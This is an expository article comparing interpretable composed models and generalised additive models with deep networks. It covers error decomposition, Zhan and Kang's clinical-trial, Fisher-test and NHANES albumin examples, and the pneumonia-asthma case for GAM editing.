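# Interpretable models composed from a hand-chosen hierarchy of base functions, compared with deep networks

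## Base functions, hierarchies and the errors a restricted model makes

An interpretable composed model is a prediction formula that people build from functions they already understand. Experts in a field choose a few such functions and arrange them in layers, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. They then estimate only a handful of numbers from data. Image classifiers and formulas for clinical-trial decisions can both take this form. The usual alternative is a deep network, which has many layers of identical simple units and thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Composed models appeal to people who must defend a prediction to a regulator, a patient or a colleague, but these models can take only the shapes that their builders thought of.

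### Choosing a function from a class

Supervised learning uses examples that pair an input x with a known output y to find a function that predicts y for new inputs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes this as two steps. A person chooses a class of functions, such as all straight lines or all quadratic curves, and an algorithm then picks one member of the class, typically the one with the smallest average error on the examples. He gives the example of a camera that counts sea bass in a coastal river. The designer summarises each picture by two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, and decides whether a straight line or a more flexible curve should separate bass from everything else before running the algorithm on the annotated pictures.

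The theory assumes that the examples and the future cases come independently from the same distribution. If the class is restrictive enough and there are many examples, then with high probability the error on the examples is close to the error on new cases for every function in the class at once. Sterkenburg calls this a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. This is useful with a small class, because a bad fit on the examples is a sign that the class is bad.

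### Taking (a² + b³)² apart

*A general, flexible and harmonious framework to construct interpretable functions* (Zhan and Kang, 2025) gives a general recipe for building such a class. It approximates the unknown relation y = G(x) by a function F(x; θ) with free parameters θ. F has layers, numbered from the output inwards. A first-layer function computes the prediction from a few intermediate variables, and second-layer functions compute those variables from the original inputs.

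A hierarchy is an arrangement of places that each hold a base function, a simple function with a known meaning and a few free parameters. The base functions allowed at a place are its candidate set. Choosing a base function for each place and fitting the parameters gives a composed model.

Their smallest example has two inputs, a and b, and the true function y = (a² + b³)². The candidate set at the top contains one function, which adds two intermediate variables and squares the sum. Each of the two places below allows either θx² or θx³, and x may be a or b. That makes four possible terms, and a composed model uses two different ones. There are six ways to choose them:

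- (θ₁a² + θ₂b³)²
- (θ₁a² + θ₂b²)²
- (θ₁a³ + θ₂b²)²
- (θ₁a³ + θ₂b³)²
- (θ₁a² + θ₂a³)²
- (θ₁b² + θ₂b³)²

For each form, gradient descent (a procedure that changes the parameters in small steps that lower the error) looks for the values of θ with the smallest mean squared error on the data. Given noiseless data, the form with a² and b³ fits perfectly at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. The form with a² and b² cannot fit perfectly, because at a = 1 the true function equals 4 when b = 1 and 0 when b = −1, while a formula in b² returns the same number for both. To choose among the six fitted forms, Zhan and Kang use a criterion that adds a penalty for complexity to the error.

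The example also shows that parameters can be hard to interpret. Parameters are identifiable when no other values give the same predictions. If both places held a², the data could determine only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, and the list of six excludes such pairs. But even in the correct form the parameters are not identifiable, because the outer square makes θ₁ = θ₂ = −1 give the same predictions as θ₁ = θ₂ = 1. Zhan and Kang acknowledge that such problems can arise and answer that they want a feasible model with good properties, "but not necessarily a unique one". That is reasonable for prediction, but not enough for someone who wants to interpret the sign of θ₁.

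In an application, the intermediate variables should be quantities that have names in the field, unlike a² and b³ in the toy example. Zhan and Kang mention the standardised outcome (x − μ)/σ, which a statistician immediately recognises as the distance from the mean in standard deviations. They advise a model's users to discuss which functions they find interpretable and then fix the sets, starting with two layers and three candidates in each set. With two places in the lower layer, this gives at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 composed models, few enough to fit them all. If none is accurate enough, the team can add layers or candidates.

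### What a deep network does instead

A unit in a deep network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It has no free parameters, and every unit in a layer normally applies the same activation. An ordinary network's flexibility therefore comes from the number of units and the weights between them, not from its activations.

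Zhan and Kang trained two networks as benchmarks. Both predict the same quantity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from three inputs. The smaller network has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of two units. Each unit has three weights and a constant, and the output has two weights and a constant, for a total of 11 parameters. The network's mean squared error on held-out data was 0.051. The larger network has two hidden layers of 60 units each and 3,961 parameters (240 + 3,660 + 61). Its error was 0.0046, about a tenth as large.

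A composed model uses few base functions, each usually richer than an activation function. The base function θx² gives a parabola with one parameter. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units gives a chain of straight pieces, and needs at least eight of them to stay within 0.01 of x² between −1 and 1. ReLU units fit some other functions better. Two of them reproduce |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which no weighted sum of x² and x³ can do.

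Zhan and Kang took the idea of successive layers from deep networks, and they point out that a deep network is a special case of their framework in which the candidate functions are activations of weighted sums. A model's readability therefore depends on which functions fill the places and how many places there are, not on layers alone.

### Three sources of error

The function that a fitting procedure returns can be worse than the best possible one for three reasons. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess error as a sum:

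E = E_app + E_est + E_opt

The approximation error E_app is the error of the best function in the class, and more data cannot remove it. The estimation error E_est comes from choosing a function using limited data, since the function that fits a sample best is seldom the best one for new cases. The optimisation error E_opt occurs when the training procedure doesn't find the parameters that best fit the data.

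Take y = x³, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the class contain only straight lines. By symmetry the best line passes through the origin. A line with slope c has a mean squared error of

1/7 − 2c/5 + c²/3,

which is smallest at c = 0.6. What remains is 4/175, or about 0.023, and a million further observations would not reduce it. Now suppose that a small, noisy sample is best fitted by a slope of 0.7. On new cases that line does worse by 0.1²/3, about 0.003, which is estimation error. If gradient descent starts from a steep line and stops too early, at 0.8, it adds another 0.010 of optimisation error. The total is 0.036. Had the builders offered cx³ instead of cx, the approximation error would have been zero, again with a single parameter. The restriction costs a lot or nothing depending on which base function they pick.

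Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, generalized this to readable models. They assume only that people can judge whether each member of a class H is readable, without defining interpretability, and call the readable subset H_I. Since H_I is a subset of H, its best member cannot beat the best member of H, so its approximation error is never smaller than that of H.

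A restricted class may well have a smaller estimation error. Dziugaite and colleagues bound this error by twice the largest gap, over all functions in the class, between error on the sample and error on new cases. They call this gap "generalization error", a term other writers use for the expected error on new cases. Removing functions from a class cannot widen the largest gap. For classifiers with two labels, the gap shrinks roughly like √(d/m), where m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four in all sixteen. Removing functions from a class cannot raise its VC dimension.

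Which effect is larger depends largely on the amount of data. Suppose the observations in the earlier example, y = x³, have added noise with variance 1. In least-squares fitting, each free coefficient adds about 1/n to the expected error, where n is the number of observations. A polynomial with ten coefficients can represent x³ exactly, but it has eight more coefficients than a line, which add about 8/n to its error. The line has the wrong shape, which adds a fixed 0.023 to its error. These two amounts are equal near n = 350. The line tends to predict better with fewer observations than that, and the polynomial with more.

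A smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case in which the smaller class loses its expected advantage. If the large class contains a nearly perfect classifier, its gap can shrink like C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the richness of the class and m is the number of training examples. For example, with 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, a large class with C = 100 that contains such a classifier has a gap of about 0.01, while a readable subclass with C = 10 that contains no good classifier has a gap of about 0.03.

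The analysis explains why published views on interpretability and accuracy seem to conflict. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that some researchers expect accuracy to fall as models become easier to explain, while others consider this rare in practice. It cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, where the main readable method trailed random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) by less than 5% in accuracy on average. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, with formulas with a few fitted parameters at the readable end and transformers, the networks behind language models, at the expressive end. It calls a model more expressive than another if it can approximate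 at least every function the other can. This ordering concerns only approximation error, so it cannot show which model will predict better when trained on data from 500 patients.

The subset argument applies only when one model class contains the other, and a network class seldom contains the composed models it competes with. A ReLU network of fixed size cannot represent a parabola exactly, and a formula made of squares and cubes cannot represent |x|. Since neither class contains the other, either can have the smaller approximation error, and a formula with the right shape can beat a large network no matter how much data both receive.

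Optimisation error gets less attention, but it can be the worst of the three for a readable model. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule, but if a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is true, no algorithm can find a good one in time polynomial in the number n of conditions. The problem becomes tractable if the answer may instead be a long list of three-way alternatives that must all hold. There are (2n)³ possible alternatives, or 64,000 for n = 20, and the bound on the number of examples needed grows like n³ instead of n. Any rule of the original form can also be written in the new one, so the approximation error does not rise, but the answer is no longer readable.

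*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that GOSDT, a method that searches for small optimal decision trees, gave sparser and more readable trees than the usual procedure but took up to a hundred times as long.

Composed models can also fail in fitting, as Zhan and Kang's results for a clinical-trial formula show. One of their composed models has eight parameters and a training error of 0.0033. Another adds a constant to the same formula. Setting the constant to zero gives the smaller model, so the larger model should be able to reach a training error at least as low. Yet its reported training error is 0.165, fifty times as high. Neither a poor choice of functions nor a shortage of data can explain this, so the remaining explanation is the fitting procedure.

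### Readable by whom

A model is inherently interpretable if people can read the model itself as its explanation. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, after the model is trained. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) requires an explanation to approximate the original model and be simple enough for a person to interpret. A composed model that is too simple misrepresents the world, whereas a post-hoc explanation that is too simple misrepresents the network but leaves its predictions unchanged.

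No measurement determines whether a formula is readable. Zhan and Kang observe that one study team may accept a model as interpretable while another treats it as a black box. Some people find deep networks interpretable because the layers break a problem into steps. A decision tree is the textbook case of a readable model, but it is no longer readable when it has hundreds of nodes. Attempts at objective scales have had odd results. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* notes that one set of criteria, by Kruschel and colleagues, ranked decision trees low.

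Dziugaite and colleagues allow for such differences, since their readable subclass may depend on the task, the audience and the notation. Notation matters because the same classifier can be clear when written one way and opaque when written another. Their one firm condition is that the judgement of what is readable must not depend on the training examples. A team breaks that condition if it fits its composed models, dislikes the errors and then adds candidates after looking at the same data. The bounds on estimation error then no longer apply to the result, but data held out until the candidate sets are final would still give an unbiased estimate of the error.

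## Go/No-Go decisions, Fisher's exact test and health-survey data

Three of Zhan and Kang's applications of their framework come from medical research. Two of them use a short formula in place of an established statistical calculation, one for the chance that a drug will pass a decision rule after a mid-stage trial and the other for the result of Fisher's exact test. In the third, the formula predicts a laboratory value from survey data on real people. All three composed models have two layers, with one base function at the top and two below it.

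### The chance of a Go decision

A company usually tests a new drug on a small group of patients in Phase 2 before deciding whether to pay for a large Phase 3 trial. According to *Quantitative decision-making in randomized Phase II studies with a time-to-event endpoint*, a significance test on the Phase 2 data is a limited guide because it assesses one small trial in isolation. Pulkstenis, Patra and Zhang (2017), in *A Bayesian paradigm for decision-making in proof-of-concept trials*, note that Phase 3 failure rates remain high and propose a Bayesian decision rule.

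In the version that Zhan and Kang study, 40 patients take the drug and some of them respond. The unknown response rate q has a prior distribution, which the trial result updates. The company names a minimum acceptable rate T_min and a higher, desired rate T_base. It makes a Go decision if

Pr(q ≥ T_min | data) > 0.8 and Pr(q ≥ T_base | data) > 0.1.

In other words, the drug must be fairly likely to reach the minimum, and the desired rate must still be a realistic possibility.

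Suppose a trial has 40 patients, T_min is 0.2, T_base is 0.3 and all values of the response rate q are equally likely beforehand. With nine responders, the probability that q is at least 0.2 is 0.70, which is too low. With ten it is 0.82, and the probability that q is at least 0.3 is 0.27, so the company goes ahead. The chance of ten or more responders is 80% if the true rate is 0.3 and 27% if it is 0.2. Before the trial starts, planners want such figures for many combinations of T_min, T_base and the assumed true rate q₀, and they usually get them by simulation. Zhan and Kang looked for a formula that gives the chance of a Go directly.

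Their candidate set for each lower place has four functions of the three inputs: a multiple of the sum of their squares, a multiple of their plain sum plus a constant, and a weighted sum with or without a constant. The set for the top place has three: a multiple of the sum of two squares, and a weighted sum with or without a constant. With different functions in the two lower places, this makes 18 forms.

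They fitted all 18 forms twice, once with the raw inputs T_min, T_base and q₀, and once with q₀ and two intermediate variables in place of T_min and T_base. The intermediate variables were the probabilities Pr(q ≥ T_min) and Pr(q ≥ T_base), calculated as if the trial had produced exactly the expected number of responders, 40 × q₀. Every form had a lower held-out error with the intermediate variables.

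The example above helps to explain why. The table keeps T_min at 0.2 and T_base at 0.3 and varies the true rate.

| True rate q₀ | Expected responders | Pr(q ≥ 0.2) | Pr(q ≥ 0.3) | Chance of a Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

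The chance of a Go and both intermediate variables follow S-shaped curves. The simple average of the two variables has no fitted parameters and is never off by more than about 0.06. With raw inputs, six of the 18 forms reduce to a weighted sum plus a constant, which is a straight line in q₀ when the targets are fixed. The best straight line through these six points has two fitted parameters, but it is off by up to 0.23 and gives an impossible probability of 1.20 at q₀ = 0.6.

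The substitution saves parameters because a smaller form can reach the same error, though the number of parameters in any given form stays the same. The saving is hard to judge because Zhan and Kang show the errors in a chart and don't print a selected formula or the network's error. The parameter count also leaves out the complexity of computing the two probabilities from a Beta distribution, a calculation that has moved from the model to its inputs.

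The main gain for a reader is that the inputs have a meaning in the decision. A model can relate the chance of a Go to the probability that the drug meets its minimum standard if the trial turns out as expected. With raw inputs, a weighted sum implies that raising T_min by 0.1 always lowers the chance of a Go by the same amount, which is wrong for a drug with a true rate of 0.6 because it is almost certain to pass with either value of T_min. But the lower layer still mixes two probabilities and a rate into outputs that have no name in statistics.

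Zhan and Kang compare this to telling the time from a picture of a clock. A network can learn to do it from the pixels, but with the angles of the hands, rounding and a lookup table are enough. They warn that an intermediate variable can also lose information, as when a trial records a continuous measurement only as "responded" or "did not respond". They therefore advise trying both sets of inputs. The new inputs in the Go/No-Go problem lose no information, because for a given q₀ a higher target always has a lower probability, so T_min and T_base can be recovered from them.

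### Imitating Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test compares the numbers of responders in two groups. It fixes the total number of responders and, assuming the treatment makes no difference, adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as extreme as the observed one. With 20 patients per group, 2 responders against 8 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.032, and 2 against 7 gives 0.064. Zhan and Kang wanted a formula that predicts whether the p-value is below 0.05 from the responder counts q₁ and q₂ and the group size n.

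Because the outcome is now a category, each candidate at the top passes a weighted sum through a logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. The candidates for the lower places are built from the response rates q₁/n and q₂/n. In the selected model, the log-odds of a significant result are

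θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃, where x₁ = a(q₁ + q₂)/n and x₂ = (bq₁ + cq₂)/(n + d).

The variable x₁ is a multiple of the overall response rate. If b and c have opposite signs, x₂ is close to a difference between the two rates.

This model has seven parameters. On held-out data it had a cross-entropy of 0.032 and agreed with Fisher's test in 98.7% of cases. The large network, with about 4,000 parameters, was practically equal, with a cross-entropy of 0.035 and an accuracy of 98.6%. The small network, with 14 parameters, had a cross-entropy of 0.550 and an accuracy of 76.3%. A model would get the same scores if it ignored its inputs and always gave a significant result a probability of 23.7%. Even one ReLU unit can compute by how much q₂ exceeds q₁, which is far more informative than a constant, so the small network probably failed in training. Beating it is therefore weak evidence for the composed model,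 and much weaker than matching the large network.

For this problem, Zhan and Kang measured complexity by the average number of parameters per layer. The average is 3.5 for the selected model (which they round to 4), 7 for the small network and 1,341 for the large one. All the composed models have two layers, so using the average instead of the total makes no real difference when comparing them. It would matter when comparing hierarchies of different depths, because adding a third layer with a single parameter would make the selected model larger but lower its average from 3.5 to 2.7.

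The formula also shows where the model must go wrong. For a fixed n, it separates significant from non-significant results with a straight line in q₁ and q₂, but the true boundary is slightly curved. With 20 patients per group, the second group needs 5 more responders than the first for a significant result if the first has none, 7 more if the first has 8, and 6 more if the first has 12. A line set at a constant difference of 6 is never off by more than one patient, which helps to explain the high accuracy.

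Large trials are a more serious problem. As n grows, n + d becomes almost the same as n, and the prediction comes to depend only on the two response rates. In Fisher's test, however, any fixed difference in rates becomes significant once the groups are large enough. Response rates of 50% and 55% are not significantly different with 100 patients per group, but they are with 2,000. No values of the seven parameters can reproduce this for all n. Testing on held-out data with the same range of group sizes as the training data cannot reveal the problem, but a statistician can find it by reading the formula. The large network may well have a similar weakness, but a statistician could not find it by reading the 4,000 weights.

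### Albumin in a national health survey

The third application uses the 2017–2018 cycle of the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Zhan and Kang predicted albumin, a protein that laboratories measure routinely, from ten other laboratory values, including creatinine, insulin, and several blood fats and vitamins. They used the 928 records with complete data.

There was no theoretical formula to start from, so the candidate sets contain general-purpose functions: a squared sum, a weighted sum of cubes, and a weighted sum with a constant. The top and lower levels of the hierarchy can each use any of these three, which gives nine forms. Each model uses only two of the ten laboratory values, so there are 45 possible pairs and 405 models to fit.

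The selected model uses creatinine and HDL cholesterol. If z₁ and z₂ are their standardised values, the prediction is

θ[a(z₁ + z₂)² + bz₁ + cz₂ + d]².

| Model | Parameters | Training error | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed model | 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0079 |
| Small network | 25 | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| Large network | 4,381 | 0.0041 | 0.0076 |

Zhan and Kang describe the three models' errors as similar, but the composed model has the highest held-out error, 11% above the small network's. It ranks first only because their selection criterion adds 0.69 for every parameter. The large network overfits, since its error almost doubles on new data. The composed model's error hardly changes, as expected with five parameters and about 700 training records.

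All three models predict individuals poorly. Zhan and Kang rescaled albumin as (log y + 3)/14, so a squared error of 0.0079 corresponds to a typical error of 1.24 in the logarithm, or a factor of about 3.5. The factor is 3.3 to 3.4 for the networks. Zhan and Kang do not report the error from predicting the average for everyone, a baseline that would show how much the laboratory values help.

The formula is short but hard to interpret. The term (z₁ + z₂)² adds standardised creatinine to standardised HDL cholesterol with equal weights. A person one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other gets the same value, zero, as a person who is average on both. Nothing in medicine suggests that these two people should be alike. Zhan and Kang explain the model with four heatmaps, one for the whole function and one for each of its three base functions. The heatmaps show how the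 prediction changes with the two inputs, but they do not give the intermediate variables a meaning.

Domain knowledge could probably have supplied a better base function. The rescaling allows albumin values from 0.05 to about 60,000, which suggests that albumin was measured in urine rather than blood. In urine, albumin and creatinine both become more concentrated when a person drinks little, so doctors usually look at their ratio. A base function containing the logarithm of creatinine would express that relationship directly, but the candidate sets offer only sums, squares and cubes of standardised values.

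### Known procedures and observed data

In the Go/No-Go and Fisher problems, a computer can calculate the correct answer for any input, so it can generate as many examples as needed. This can make estimation error very small, and most of the remaining error comes from approximation or a failure in fitting. Readers can also check the formula against the exact calculation, including outside the training range. One application shows that a few well-chosen functions can imitate a known procedure about as closely as a large network, and the other shows that better inputs help. They are weaker evidence that the method can discover an unknown relationship, because the builders already knew which quantities mattered. For example, the Go/No-Go inputs are nearly the same probabilities that the rule compares with its thresholds.

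In the survey, two people with identical values on all ten tests can still have different albumin levels, so even a perfect model would make errors, and nobody knows how large they would be. The small network shows only that a held-out error of 0.0071 is achievable. The composed model's extra error of 0.0008 could come from its function having the wrong shape or from the eight laboratory values it leaves out, since both networks received all ten. A network trained on creatinine and HDL cholesterol alone would help separate these causes, but Zhan and Kang do not report one. They limited the model to two inputs mainly to draw the heatmaps.

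Another sample of 928 people might lead to a different pair of variables than creatinine and HDL cholesterol. Zhan and Kang acknowledge that their method does not measure the probability of selecting a particular model or the uncertainty of its fitted parameters. They suggest repeating the whole analysis on resampled data, but note that this takes a lot of computation because each repetition involves training networks. They also accept that simple functions and few layers may increase the error. When theory gives little guidance, as in the survey, much depends on which candidates the study team chooses, because the procedure will return the best of the 405 models even if none has a sensible interpretation.

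Identifiability is a problem in all three applications. Zhan and Kang say that it is relatively easy to choose identifiable base functions within a single layer, but problems arise between layers when the top function multiplies a quantity that a lower function has already multiplied. In the Fisher model, doubling θ₁ and halving a leaves every prediction unchanged, and the seven parameters could be replaced by five. The albumin model's five parameters could be replaced by four. The largest Go/No-Go form has ten parameters but is a weighted sum of three inputs plus a constant, which needs only four. A study team could avoid this by fixing the redundant multipliers at 1 before fitting. The models would then make the same predictions with fewer parameters, and a reader could interpret the size of those that remain.

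## Additive models: one curve for each input

Zhan and Kang's albumin formula used two of ten laboratory values and could combine them only through sums, squares and cubes. A generalised additive model (GAM) can keep all ten inputs and lets the data determine the shape of each one's effect. Hastie and Tibshirani introduced these models in 1986. With D inputs, they have the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D),

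where E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant and each f is a curve that depends on one input. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding makes sense. For a house price it usually changes nothing, and for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

An additive model is the shallowest hierarchy in wide use, with a sum at the top and functions of one input below it. People choose this structure and the link function, but each lower function can be any curve that the fitting method can produce. The model may have thousands of parameters, but one plot per input shows everything it does.

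Adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 1 from f₂ changes no prediction, so the curves need a fixed level. *Generalized Sparse Additive Models* (Haris, Simon and Shojaie, 2022) uses the standard solution of making each curve average zero over the training data.

### Splines, trees and small networks

The oldest way to fit the curves uses splines, which are chains of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The procedure minimises

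prediction loss + λ × (roughness of f₁ + … + roughness of f_D),

where roughness can be, for example, the total squared second derivative. A small λ allows wiggly curves, and a very large one forces every curve to become a straight line.

Haris and colleagues add a second penalty that removes unhelpful inputs. If s of the D inputs matter and their curves have two well-behaved derivatives, the error shrinks like s × n^(−4/5) as the number of observations n grows, plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of D. The usual rate for an unrestricted smooth function of D inputs is n^(−4/(4+D)). With ten relevant inputs and 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, the additive rate gives 0.006 and the unrestricted rate gives 0.07. The additive rate applies only if the true relationship is additive.

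Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) build the curves from decision trees. All curves start flat. For each input in turn, the algorithm fits a shallow tree on that input to the model's current errors and adds a small fraction of the tree to the input's curve. After many rounds, each curve is a step function with many small steps. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues found that splines smoothed away details that the trees captured. Their spline model was only about as accurate as logistic regression, in which every curve is a straight line.

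A Neural Additive Model (NAM) gives each input its own small network and trains all the networks together. A typical network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with 6,401 parameters in total. Readers don't have to interpret these parameters, because they can plot a network with one input and one output as a curve.

### Sharing basis functions

NAMs become very large when there are many inputs. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replace the separate networks with a single one that turns a number x into B outputs, h₁(x) to h_B(x). Each input then gets its own weighted sum of these shared functions:

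f_i(x_i) = a_i1 h₁(x_i) + … + a_iB h_B(x_i).

If the shared functions were x, x² and x³, every curve would be a cubic with its own coefficients. A Neural Basis Model learns its shared functions during training, so they have no meaning in advance, unlike hand-chosen base functions, and a reader looks only at the finished curves. With B = 100 shared functions, the shared network has 62,820 parameters and each input adds about 100 more. A NAM has about as many parameters as this model for ten inputs and 39 times as many for a thousand.

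Radenovic and colleagues also prove a bound on the cost of sharing. They assume that the curves belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions built from a kernel k(x, z) that links a function's values at x and z. The kernel is a sum of fixed, mutually orthogonal patterns ω_j:

k(x, z) = λ₁ω₁(x)ω₁(z) + λ₂ω₂(x)ω₂(z) + …

The spectral-decay assumption is that the weights λ_j fall at least exponentially:

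λ_j ≤ C₁ exp(−C₂ j^γ).

The assumption means that a few patterns account for almost all the shapes the curves can take. It suits very smooth curves but fails for the function spaces behind ordinary splines, where the weights fall only like a power of j.

Let ĝ be the model with B shared functions that fits the training data best, and g* the best additive model with no limit on B. For a loss that never changes faster than the prediction, such as absolute error, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

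L(ĝ) − L(g*) ≤ 2B_w √(B/n) + D(C₂/C₁) exp(−B^γ) + 5√(log(4/δ)/n).

L is the expected loss on new data, and B_w limits the size of the vector of input weights. The first term is the estimation error, which grows with B. The second is the approximation error from using only B functions, and it falls exponentially as B increases. If we ignore constants and take γ = 1, the second term falls to 0.006 with twelve functions for a thousand inputs, and with nineteen for a million. B therefore needs to grow only like log D.

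The proof gives C₁/C₂ where the theorem has C₂/C₁, and it needs γ ≥ 1, which the assumption does not include. Neither problem affects the logarithmic growth of B. A more important limit is that B_w grows like √D if all inputs matter equally, so more inputs can still require much more data. The bound also compares ĝ only with other additive models, so it does not include the error from assuming additivity.

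Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, limit the steepness of the curves instead. If a model selects K inputs and no curve has a slope above S, it needs roughly KS²/ε² observations to come within ε of the best such model. The total number of inputs affects this requirement only through logarithmic factors, and the size of the networks that represent the curves does not affect it.

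### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.) The researchers still rejected the networks, because a less accurate but readable method had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The networks had surely learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

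Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models to data from that project, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The AUC was 0.854 with one curve per input and 0.858 with ten pairwise terms added, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The plot for asthma again showed a negative score, meaning lower risk.

The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The model predicts the risk of death with the care patients received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without that care. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said the unedited model was correct for actuarial use but needed repair before being used for treatment decisions.

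An expert can fix this without retraining the model, by setting the asthma score to zero or redrawing it as positive. Every curve averages zero, so deleting one leaves the average score unchanged.

The scores are in log-odds, so a reader can also calculate how each one changes a prediction. A total score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk from 10% to 13.6%, and being under 50 subtracts 0.27, which lowers it from 10% to 7.8%.

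The plots revealed problems that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, perhaps because they too led to faster care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease, and says the networks of the 1990s probably learned the same patterns without anyone noticing, since the rule-based method had not found them. An odd gap in the plot for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no values between 40 and 120, because someone had coded every rate in that range as zero, for "normal".

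Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a tool for editing such curves on screen, and used it with a physician to edit the pneumonia model, as described in *Interpretability, Then What?* They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed a sudden rise in risk between ages 86 and 87, and removed an implausible drop above age 100. The last edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients. Such a figure measures how much an edit changes accuracy, but not whether the edit is right. The patients in the sample received the same care as those in the training data, so a model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk will look better than one in which it doesn't.

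### What a sum of curves cannot express

An additive model assumes that the effect of one input never depends on another. Suppose y = x₁x₂, where the two inputs are independent and each averages zero. For any curve f₁,

E[x₁x₂ f₁(x₁)] = E[x₁ f₁(x₁)] × E[x₂] = 0,

and the same holds for f₂. The outcome is therefore uncorrelated with everything the model can add up, so any curve that isn't flat only increases the squared error. The best additive model predicts zero for everyone, however much data it has. A composed model with the base function θx₁x₂ fits perfectly with one parameter.

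The loss can also be tiny. If the length x₁ and width x₂ of a rectangle vary independently around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the best additive model of its area is 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 100. It leaves out only (x₁ − 10)(x₂ − 10), which accounts for 1/201 of the area's variance. A logarithmic link removes this error, because the logarithm of a product of positive numbers is a sum of logarithms. Choosing g is therefore a modelling decision, like choosing the top function in one of Zhan and Kang's hierarchies.

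The usual fix is to add functions of two inputs, f_ij(x_i, x_j), which are plotted as heatmaps. With 46 inputs there are 1,035 possible pairs, so Caruana and colleagues fitted the single curves first, ranked the pairs by how well they explained the remaining errors, and kept ten. One heatmap showed that the risk of death rises with age in patients without cancer but falls with age in patients with cancer.

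*InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that additive models with functions of one and two inputs match the best methods on many tabular datasets. Radenovic and colleagues ran both their additive model with pairs and an ordinary deep network on six datasets, and the additive model matched or beat the network on five. On the sixth, where the task was to predict the type of forest on a patch of land, accuracy was 73.7% with single curves, 89.1% with pairs and 96.9% with the network. Adding functions of three inputs raised the additive model's accuracy to 96.3%, but Radenovic and colleagues do not consider that version interpretable.

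### Curves that depend on conditions

A heatmap is harder to use than a curve. When an input appears in several heatmaps, no single plot shows its effect. Dividing a joint effect between two inputs also requires a separate rule such as SHAP. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes Conditionally Additive Local Models (CALMs), which give an input several curves and a simple condition for choosing among them. In a model of hourly bike rentals, 8 a.m. adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

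The algorithm starts with a black-box model, by default XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. For each input whose effect varies a lot in that model, it grows a small tree that divides the data according to the other inputs, so that the effect is more uniform within each part. It keeps only the trees that clearly help reproduce the black box. Finally, it fits a curve for each part to the original data.

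The benchmark covers 24 tabular datasets, including those in the table below. The first four rows give the typical error, and the last two give accuracy.

| Prediction task | EBM | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Power-plant output | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
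| Customers who leave | 88.7% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% |

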